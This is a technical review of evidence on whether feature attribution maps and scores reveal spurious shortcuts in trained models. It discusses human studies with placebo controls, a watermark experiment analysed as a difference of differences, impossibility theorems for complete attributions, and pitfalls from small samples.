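In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds pasted onto a sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, so it had learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Random noise scored almost zero.

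They also tried a second ideal map, which weights the first by the method's own map for the background without the animal. With this map, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad rose from 0.075 to 0.98, the highest score. These scores largely reflect how closely a method's map for the full image matches its own map for the background alone. The researchers concluded that attributions can identify a spurious background, but their only baseline was random noise. Without a normal network for comparison, we can't tell whether the maps would have highlighted the bamboo anyway.

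In the same study, 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, played the role of quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. One model had learned to recognise breeds by the background of the picture, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs.

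| Map shown | Average rating of the normal model | Average rating of the reliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The researchers conclude that participants were uncertain and did not convincingly reject the reliant model. That seems to slightly understate the results for gradients and SmoothGrad, where the ratings fell by more than a point and a half. With integrated gradients, however, participants rated the reliant model slightly higher than the normal one. Because everyone in the study saw maps, we can't tell how many people would have become suspicious just from seeing every pug on a highway.

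Participants firmly rejected models with some other faults, such as randomised training labels, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. A spurious feature can't be detected this way, because the predictions stay correct as long as the feature is present.

### Known and unknown artefacts

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added normal networks and a group of people who saw no explanations. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and pictures of dogs. In each dataset, they linked one class to a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They tested gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

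An auditor who knows to look for the tag can check whether the map of a tagged image concentrates on it. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, first for the reliant networks and then for the normal ones.

| Method | Hands: reliant, normal | Knees: reliant, normal | Dogs: reliant, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.51, 0.42 | 0.71, 0.76 |
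| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

The reliant networks' scores are less impressive when compared with the normal networks' scores. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps of networks that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal map than those of networks that depended on it. The gaps between the two kinds of network were widest for the hands, at about 0.2 for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues single out guided backpropagation as especially prone to false alarms, because its maps for normal networks resemble the ideal map most. But its maps for reliant networks also resemble the ideal map most, and its gap is the widest or nearly the widest in all three collections.

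All four methods failed to reveal that networks relied on blur, even when the researchers knew about the blur. The similarity between these networks' attribution maps and the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

For unknown artefacts, the researchers imagined an auditor who sees only images without the artefact, and compared the reliant and normal networks' maps of such images. Similar maps would give the auditor no reason for concern. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. The researchers concluded that none of the methods would reliably alert the auditor. The lower figures are hard to interpret. They indicate weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, which the auditor might take as a warning, but the comparison lacks a baseline for the similarity between two normal networks' maps. Gradient maps are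 noisy, so two normal networks might differ just as much.

A correct attribution map cannot highlight an artefact that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example in which researchers added a patch to training images. When the network misclassified a test image without the patch, a Grad-CAM map of that image could not reveal the cause. The paper's method looks for the cause in the training images. An auditor should therefore draw images from the training data, because any artefact the model learned from that data must appear there.

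In the human part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious signals. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, and another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-supplied concept, such as "tag". The table gives median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Not told: normal model | Not told: reliant model | Told: normal model | Told: reliant model |
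|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about the signals and had TCAV results rejected the reliant model. People who saw SmoothGrad maps did rate it a point below the normal model, whereas those who saw only predictions never rated it lower. The maps made people more doubtful but did not persuade them to reject the model, which is a poor result if this is the last check before a hospital starts using it.

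### Placebo explanations

Any chart may change how people approach a task, so a group that sees no explanation is not a complete control. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, therefore gave some participants a placebo of random importance scores. They showed 796 online workers bar charts of feature importance for pairs of models that predict Airbnb listing prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model in each pair had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, and the test listings were all from New York. The Los Angeles models had looked better in validation, so the task resembles the auditor's problem of spotting a model that will fail after deployment.

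| Source of the scores | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% correct | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

People did as well with the placebo as with lasso (54.2%), so lasso's small lead over the 50% expected from guessing isn't evidence that its attributions helped. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with useless charts chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in 6 of the 10 examples with 27 features and 5 of the 10 with 19. SHAP beat the placebo by about 7 percentage points overall, by 9 points with 27 features and 3 points with 19. With ridge regression and 27 features, people did 13.5 points worse than with the placebo's random numbers.

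The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). Participants studied the decisions of a classifier trained on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, then had to predict its decisions on new pictures without any explanations. People who had studied Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or occlusion maps (occlusion covers one part of the image at a time) predicted significantly better than people who had seen no maps. Placebo maps, which showed visually striking regions and were computed without the model, did not help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same three-arm design, calls this control critical and notes that earlier studies lacked it. Asking people to predict the model's decisions also guards against false alarms to some extent, since someone who wrongly suspects that the classifier relies on snow will make wrong predictions.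 In another experiment in the 2021 study, though, none of the attribution methods helped.

Few trials from 2025 and 2026 tested whether attributions reveal spurious correlations. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, not whether the classifier was sound. *DEXTER* (2025) included the necessary control, with one classifier trained with gender bias and another trained without it, but the 100 crowd workers judged written reports instead of maps. A systematic review of clinical studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a trial with 35 neurosurgeons, whose diagnostic accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The additional gain with the maps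 was not significant, and when the maps prompted neurosurgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) show why a placebo is still necessary in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. They then showed 83 people its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant information, such as its overall accuracy and profiles of similar candidates. They left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed this rule. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer noticed in the other two groups, and those who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. An attribution map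 that looks just as thorough may reassure people in the same way, so it has to be informative enough to overcome that effect.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations that accompanied SHAP values. Participants correctly judged the size of a model's error 45% of the time with no text, 48% with the correct text and 46% with a text written for a different prediction. These differences were well within chance. Confidence was slightly higher with either text. Every group saw the SHAP values, so the experiment does not test the attributions themselves. A placebo test of the attributions could use the procedure in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, which shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians, so the display looked the same but no longer matched the model.

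### The watermark experiment

A person can only use what a map contains. Clark and colleagues left people out of their 2026 *Feature salience* study and measured whether maps differ between networks that use a watermark as a shortcut and networks that do not. They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- In the linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture.
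- In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was no help in telling them apart.
- In the third version, no picture had it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, with five random starts for each of five random splits of the data. They tested every network on all three kinds of test picture. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

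| Training pictures | Linked test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The linked networks' performance collapsed when the watermark stopped predicting the class, which shows that they used the shortcut. The balanced networks did equally well on all three.

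Next, they made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps with five methods: integrated gradients, gradient SHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture, so a score of 1 means no special emphasis on the watermark. Their baselines were the raw picture and a Laplace edge filter.

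The integrated gradients score for cat pictures with the watermark, averaged over five networks, was 1.89 for linked training, 1.72 for balanced training and 2.44 for networks that had never seen a watermark. Without the watermark, the scores were 1.11, 1.03 and 1.17. The score was higher with the watermark in every case, and the difference was largest for the networks that had never seen one and so could not have learned anything about it.

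Across all three kinds of training, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the scores, depending on the method. For the two baselines, the figures were 39% and 51%. The difference between linked and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Moving the watermark to random positions gave similar results.

A second experiment used lightness, which has no location in the picture. Clark and colleagues converted 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles into hue, lightness and saturation. For the linked version, they darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. For the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained on the linked version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures. However, four of the five methods assigned the lightness channel more importance in brighter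 pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned.

Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and lightened pictures, but only for the linked networks, which is what an auditor would want. Its maps were among those that barely changed in the 2020 debugging study when researchers randomised a network's upper layers, so a method can evidently fail that test and still succeed on this one. On watermarks, however, deconvolution did no better than the other methods.

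The researchers repeated the watermark experiment with the same pictures but inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The newly trained networks were as accurate and as dependent on the watermark as the earlier ones. However, gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance with the watermark than without it, and so did integrated gradients for the linked and balanced networks. For integrated gradients, this is partly because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from its reference value. If that value is 0, a bright watermark gets a large multiplier under the usual encoding and a small one under the inverted encoding. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, as did the edge filter.

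### A difference between differences

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing the change in a group that it affected with the change over the same period in a group that it did not. The watermark experiment has the same structure. The first difference is how much the score rises when someone adds the watermark to a picture. The second is how much larger that rise is for linked networks than for balanced ones. For integrated gradients on cat pictures, this gives

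(1.89 − 1.11) − (1.72 − 1.03) = 0.78 − 0.69 = 0.09

The table gives the same calculation for each method.

| Method | Rise, linked networks | Rise, balanced networks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| LRP-ε | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

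The balanced networks show that about 88% of the rise for integrated gradients, and 72% for LRP-αβ, would have occurred without any shortcut. A study without these networks would have had only the first column of numbers. Its researchers could have shown that the network relied on the watermark, that the map highlighted it, and that the highlight disappeared with the watermark. They would naturally have concluded that the map had revealed the shortcut.

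The edge filter's result could have been some warning, since it rose almost as much as integrated gradients did. In the horse example, Lapuschkin and colleagues did have a second model, whose map did not highlight the source tag. But the second model was a neural network and the model that relied on the tag was not, so their maps could differ for other reasons.

The last column also shows that the maps contain some information about the shortcut, since all five methods beat the edge filter, whose difference is zero by construction. The subtraction may understate their success, because a correct map for a linked network should also highlight the empty spot where a watermark is missing. With integrated gradients, the scores for pictures without the watermark were 0.08 higher for linked than for balanced networks. Subtracting this reduces the difference from 0.17, the value on watermarked pictures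 alone, to 0.09.

The figure of 3% also makes the methods look weaker than they are, because most of the variance comes from adding and removing the watermark. An auditor needs the scores to separate the two kinds of network on watermarked pictures. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the published means and standard errors imply that a linked network would score higher than a balanced one in about 69% of random pairs of cat pictures with integrated gradients and 75% with LRP-αβ. Guessing would give 50%. Each score is an average over five networks, so an auditor with a single network would do worse. By the same calculation, networks trained without watermarks would score higher than linked ones about 90% of the time with integrated gradients, so an auditor who suspected whichever network highlighted the watermark more would usually pick the wrong one.

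Looking at many maps together does not solve the problem. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes clustering the maps of many images and inspecting the clusters as a common way to search for unknown shortcuts. Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern of variation from the maps of 1,440 watermarked pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern for every method and every kind of training, including training without watermarks. A cluster of maps showing the watermark would therefore be weak evidence that the network uses it.

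### Objections to the experiment

The scores use absolute values, which discard the sign of each pixel's contribution and may lose the information that matters most. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels. In a linked network, each pixel adds 1 to the "dog" score. In a balanced network, five add 1 and five subtract 1. The absolute total is 10 in both networks, but the signed total is 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Integrated gradients are supposed to add up to the change in output, so their signed total over the watermark might separate the two kinds of network much better. Clark and colleagues used absolute values because they wanted a measure of general importance, which matches how people read a heat map that shows only magnitudes. Their result does not apply to an auditor who adds up the signed scores.

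Another objection is that a network may react to a watermark that was absent from its training data. The AUROC figures support this, since networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on linked ones. The linked pictures would have been easier to classify if the watermark had pushed predictions towards "dog", so on average it seems to have pushed them towards "cat". If so, attributions that highlighted the watermark described these networks at least partly correctly. Balanced networks may also process the watermark to detect what lies under it.

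This weakens the claim that the maps are largely independent of the model. When balanced networks were compared with networks that had never seen a watermark, the type of training explained 10% to 33% of the variance, so the maps do depend on what a network has learned. But if the maps highlight a shortcut, a correction for noise and a reaction to something unfamiliar in the same way, an auditor cannot use them to tell which networks have the shortcut, even though the maps may be accurate in all three cases.

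The experiment covers only one small architecture, with each attribution method at its default settings. The results with inverted colours suggest that a different reference value could make a considerable difference. The shortcut was also only moderately strong, since a classifier using the watermark alone would get only 80% of the linked pictures right. A network that depended completely on the watermark might have produced a larger difference. Larger networks, other settings and stronger shortcuts could improve the results, but showing this would require a study with its own balanced networks.

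### Testing the suspected feature directly

An auditor who already suspects the watermark can test it without an attribution map, by adding it to pictures or removing it and recording the predictions. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their suspicion about the horse pictures this way. In the watermark experiment, switching from linked to balanced test pictures lowered the linked networks' AUROC by 0.13 and left the balanced networks' AUROC unchanged, which separated the two groups far more clearly than the maps did. That comparison requires labelled pictures, unlike the spurious score, which can be computed from predictions alone.

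The direction of the change helps to distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. A shortcut pushes predictions towards the class it was linked to in training. If a network uses the watermark to correct for what the watermark covers, its predictions should change differently from picture to picture, with no consistent push towards one class. The spurious score counts only changes towards the linked class, so it will usually be low for such a network.

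Edits can also cause false alarms, because an edited input may be unfamiliar to the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, measured how much a language model's predictions changed when they removed words at random. For a model trained on long film reviews, this random baseline scored 0.16 on similar reviews and 0.27 on short sentences from another collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor should therefore also make a control edit, such as adding a meaningless mark of the same size and brightness as the watermark. If the watermark turns 60 of 100 cats into dogs and the control mark turns 5, the watermark's design matters, not just the disturbance to the image.

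Direct tests work for features that maps handle badly. An auditor can blur a background or darken a whole picture and check whether the predictions change. But the auditor has to think of the feature first, and maps might help by suggesting candidates. A false alarm then only means one more edit, so the watermark results are less damaging for this use. All five methods would have flagged the watermark as a candidate, but so would the edge filter. Maps are therefore worth computing only if they lead to more real shortcuts than the edge filter does for the same number of edits. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses part of this question by using maps to locate possible shortcut regions in a trained model, then intervening on those regions to see whether the model's performance changes.

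## Proofs that some attributions can do no better than guessing

A proof can cover a whole family of methods, whereas an experiment like the watermark study can test only a few methods and networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any method with two common properties, completeness and linearity, can fail to improve on random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves near an input.

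### Completeness and linearity

Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If a method uses many reference inputs, the average output over all of them replaces f(x′).

The proof applies linearity to models of the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), where each feature has its own function. A linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. For these models, a method with both properties must give feature j the score gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ).

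Integrated gradients and the version of SHAP that treats features as independent have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, because the slope at x does not depend on the output at the reference.

### Three models with the same score

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which must be f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a lender's model has one input, an applicant's savings x, and the reference value is 0. An applicant with x = 2 wants to know whether saving a little more would raise the model's output. Here are three models the lender might have:

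- The rising model's output climbs steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and keeps climbing at the same rate.
- The peaked model's output climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls by 1 for each further unit of savings.
- The flat model's output climbs from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Complete score at 2 | Gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
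| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Peaked | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every complete method gives the applicant's savings a score of 1 in all three models, although saving more would help in one, hurt in another and make no difference in the third. Sundararajan and colleagues used the flat model's function to show that a gradient can miss a contribution. For this applicant, however, the gradient of 0 correctly shows that saving more would make no difference, which the score of 1 does not show.

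Averaging over many reference inputs does not solve the problem, because a model can have any slope at x = 2 while higher or lower outputs elsewhere keep the average the same.

### The proof as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Here the null hypothesis is that saving a little more would not raise the output, and the alternative is that it would. The test looks at the attribution and answers "rises" with some probability p, which may depend on the scores. They judge it by its worst cases:

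- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" among all models whose output does rise.
- Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "does not rise" among all models whose output does not.

The rising and peaked models have the same score, so the test must use the same p for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

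Someone who ignores the attribution and answers "rises" with probability p gets a sum of 1, and no test based on the score can do better.

Adding features does not help distinguish a rising function from a peaked one, because each feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own function. One can still swap the two functions without changing any score. An auditor also cannot use the scores to determine whether a model responds to a suspected spurious feature at all, since the rising and flat models have the same score too.

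Because sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, the theorem shows that a method can fail but not how often. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any average depends on how likely one thinks each model is.

### When the assumptions fail

The proof only works if the class of models includes functions like the rising and peaked ones, as neural networks do. But suppose the applicant knows that the slope of the lender's model never changes by more than 0.2 per unit of savings. A score of 1 means that the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, so the slope at 2 must be between 0.3 and 0.7. The applicant can therefore tell from the score that the output is rising at 2.

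Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, develop this idea into a general theory. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for sufficiently shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are small enough. A trained network is probably smoother than the least smooth function its architecture allows, but to rely on that, a user needs a bound on how fast the network's output can change, which an attribution map does not supply.

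The proof also assumes that the user knows nothing else about the model, which is rarely true. The applicant could tell the two models apart by asking for a second attribution at x = 2.5, where the score would be 1.25 for the rising model and 0.5 for the peaked one. However, the change in a complete score is the change in output, so the applicant could learn the same thing by running the model at both values. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations.

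Finally, the theorem concerns behaviour near x, but a complete attribution can still correctly measure the effect of replacing a feature with its reference value. In an additive model, the output falls by exactly gⱼ(xⱼ) − gⱼ(x′ⱼ) when a tester does this to feature j. The theorem is therefore compatible with the removal tests in which integrated gradients beat a random ranking. The applicant could also move the reference value to 2.5, the savings level they are asking about. The score would then measure the relevant difference, which is −0.25 for the rising model and 0.5 for the peaked one.

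*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also includes experiments on trained neural networks, which matter because a worst case might never occur in practice. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing when used to infer how the networks behaved near an input.

### Running the model instead

Once users have defined their question, they can answer it by running the model repeatedly. They choose a range of inputs around x, draw random inputs from it, and check how often the output behaves in the way they asked about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works, and argue that it can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

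The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. About 20,000 are enough in their example with 10 features. They also prove that no other way of querying the model could do much better in the worst case.

Suppose the output changes only when every feature is in the upper half of its range. Each added feature halves the chance that a random input meets this condition, so the number of queries needed to see the change grows exponentially. With 10 features, one random input in 1,024 meets the condition, and a user needs about 3,070 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once. With 20 features, they need about 3.1 million.

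Narrower questions take far fewer queries to answer. If a user varies a single feature and the output changes on at least 1% of that feature's range, 300 random queries will reveal the change with 95% probability, however many other features the model has. An auditor who adds a watermark to a picture is asking such a question, because the edit treats thousands of pixels as one feature that is either present or absent.

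Attributions can sometimes reduce the number of queries. If a user knows that a model with 100 features is linear, one gradient reveals all 100 weights, while direct queries would take 101 runs. *XAudit* (2022) found that the reduction varies greatly with the model class and explanation type. It was significant in average-case experiments, despite discouraging worst-case results.

These savings depend on the explanations being genuine. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider users who do not trust the company that supplies both the predictions and the explanations. The users pool everything they receive and check it for consistency. If the data has many features, they may need a very large number of queries to detect explanations that the company has made up.

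### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a single model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit for people who want a ranking of features that holds across retrained models. They consider collinear features, meaning features that are strongly correlated, and three properties of a ranking:

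- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The proof assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. For example, a complete ranking of a tumour's perimeter and area must put one above the other, say perimeter above area. A stable ranking must keep that order for every model, including one that relies more on area, and for that model the ranking is not faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, so the remaining question is when the assumption holds.

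The justification is symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping the two inputs of any model gives an equally accurate model with the two attribution scores exchanged. A random training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so each feature has an even chance of getting the higher score.

This argument applies equally to two independent features with identical effects, so it does not depend on correlation, although the paper lists zero correlation as a way to avoid the result. Correlation matters because it makes features with different effects hard to tell apart. The table shows how often the order of two features flipped between retrained models in a simulation where their effects averaged 1.

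| Correlation | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |

The exact figures are doubtful, because another simulation in the same paper, with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, found no flips instead of 48%.

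Caraker and colleagues also trained 50 tree-based models with different random seeds on measurements of 569 breast tumours, and ranked the 30 features by their average absolute SHAP values. The largest perimeter and the largest area of a tumour's cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 flipped more than 10% of the time. But each seed also changed how the tumours were split into training and test sets. When the researchers kept the split fixed, the number of such pairs fell to 102.

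In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one pair of correlated features whose order flipped more than 10% of the time across 20 retrained models. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could flip, and the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the others. On data from 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable. Applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, so their order never changed.

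Retraining a neural network also changes its attributions. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained with different seeds. The attribution methods may not be the cause, since equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the signal.

Which of the three properties to give up depends on the purpose. An auditor of one deployed model can give up stability, because a faithful ranking should change when the model does. A scientist who wants to know which measurements predict cancer should accept ties instead. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied when the remaining difference could be chance. Averages over 25 models still disagreed about perimeter and area 30% of the time. The disagreement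 fell to 0% with 50 models, but probably only because they had trained just 50, which left a single average to compute. By their own formula, about 120 models are needed.

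## Errors that small samples cause

Even when compared with the right baseline, an attribution method can pass or fail a test by chance if a sample is too small. Most of these studies use thousands of images, so the small sample is usually of something else, such as random draws, trained models or training examples.

### Too few random draws

A p-value from B random draws can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), because the formula counts the observed result as an extra draw. With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, the p-value doubles to 0.095.

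The first version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, used 20 randomised networks for its probes, compared with 100 in the version described earlier. It tested each of BERT's 12 layers and describes no correction for testing several layers. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, so a layer would need a p-value of about 0.0042 or less. That takes at least 239 randomised networks, because the smallest p-value 239 networks can give is 1/240, which equals 0.05/12. With 20 or even 100 networks, no layer could pass the corrected threshold, however much BERT had learned.

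This weakens both of the study's results on BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. If no layer had learned anything and the layers were independent, at least one would beat all 20 randomised networks 44% of the time. Layers in a network are not independent, so chance could also raise the scores of several neighbouring layers at once.

No layer was significant for sentiment, but the test had little power with only 20 randomised networks. A BERT layer that does better than 97% of all possible randomised networks would beat all 20, as significance requires, in only 54% of experiments. With 100 randomised networks, the same layer could lose to as many as four and still be significant, so it would reach significance in 82% of experiments.

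Phipson and Smyth show that a permutation test that leaves out the added 1 still has a false-positive rate of at least 1/(B + 1), however strict its stated threshold. In their example with 30,000 genes, a threshold of 5% divided by the number of genes would require 599,999 permutations for each gene.

More draws don't help if there are only a few distinct arrangements to draw from. Lei and Sudijono discuss placebo tests that compare one treated region with N − 1 others. The p-value moves in steps of 1/N, and the test has no power if the significance threshold is below 1/N. A study of terrorism in the Basque Country had 17 regions, so its p-value could not fall below 0.059. The p-value of 0.026 for California's tobacco tax is the lowest possible with 39 states. If one other state had diverged as much as California, the p-value would have been 0.051.

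Arroyo (2025), in *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan*, compared San Juan with six other towns after the city restricted late-night alcohol sales. With six comparisons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/7, or 0.143. Arroyo added seven placebo dates from before the law, which lowered the minimum to 1/14, or 0.071. San Juan's change was the largest of the 14, but the resulting p-value of 0.071 was still not significant at 5%. That p-value also depends on treating earlier dates in San Juan as interchangeable with other towns.

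A large number of draws can hide the same limit. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched a language model for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that make it respond to how often a symbol occurs in its prompt. For each run, they drew 120 random sets of heads, matched to the chosen set by size and layer. For one type of prompt, the chosen set was a single head. Each layer has 16 heads, so only 16 sets match, and an exact p-value cannot fall below 1/16. The effect size is better evidence here. Ablating the chosen head removed 91% of the response, compared with an average of 2% for the random sets.

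### Counting images instead of models

Thousands of images from five models are only five replications of the training. Suppose five networks each score 1,440 images of their own, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between images and 0.2 between networks. The variance of the overall average is

0.2²/5 + 0.5²/7,200 = 0.0080 + 0.00003

The standard error is therefore 0.090, and a million more images would hardly reduce it. A tester who treats the 7,200 scores as independent will calculate 0.006, which is 14 times too small. If two such groups differ by 0.05, the tester will report a difference of 5.6 standard errors instead of 0.4.

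Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks of each kind for their watermark study, but their significance tests used scores for 1,440 test images, each averaged over five networks from a single split of the data. The tests gave p < 10⁻¹⁶ for the difference between linked and balanced training, although the type of training explained at most 3% of the variance. Such a p-value shows that these five linked networks would also differ from these five balanced ones on further images, but not that newly trained networks would differ in the same direction.

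A test with the right unit would pair each linked network with a balanced one trained on the same photographs, and subtract one score from the other. If the link had no effect on the maps, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. The two most extreme are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. This test therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level with five pairs, but it can with six, where the smallest p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

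Using all 25 pairs would remove this limit, but the pairs aren't fully independent. Five networks share each split, and any two training sets of 6,720 images drawn at random from the same 9,600 share about 4,700 images. The 25 pairs are therefore good evidence about new random starts on these photographs but weaker evidence about new photographs.

Economists call this the problem of few clusters. When a state passes a law, it affects all residents together, so a survey of thousands of people may contain only six independent clusters. Hagemann (2017), in *Placebo Inference on Treatment Effects When the Number of Clusters Is Small*, computes one estimate per cluster, compares the treated and untreated averages, and repeats the comparison for every way of assigning the treatment. Three treated and three untreated clusters allow 20 assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20,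 or 0.05. In his simulations with three clusters of each kind, this test was more powerful than a sign-flip test and a test based on the t distribution. With six of each kind, the methods gave similar results.

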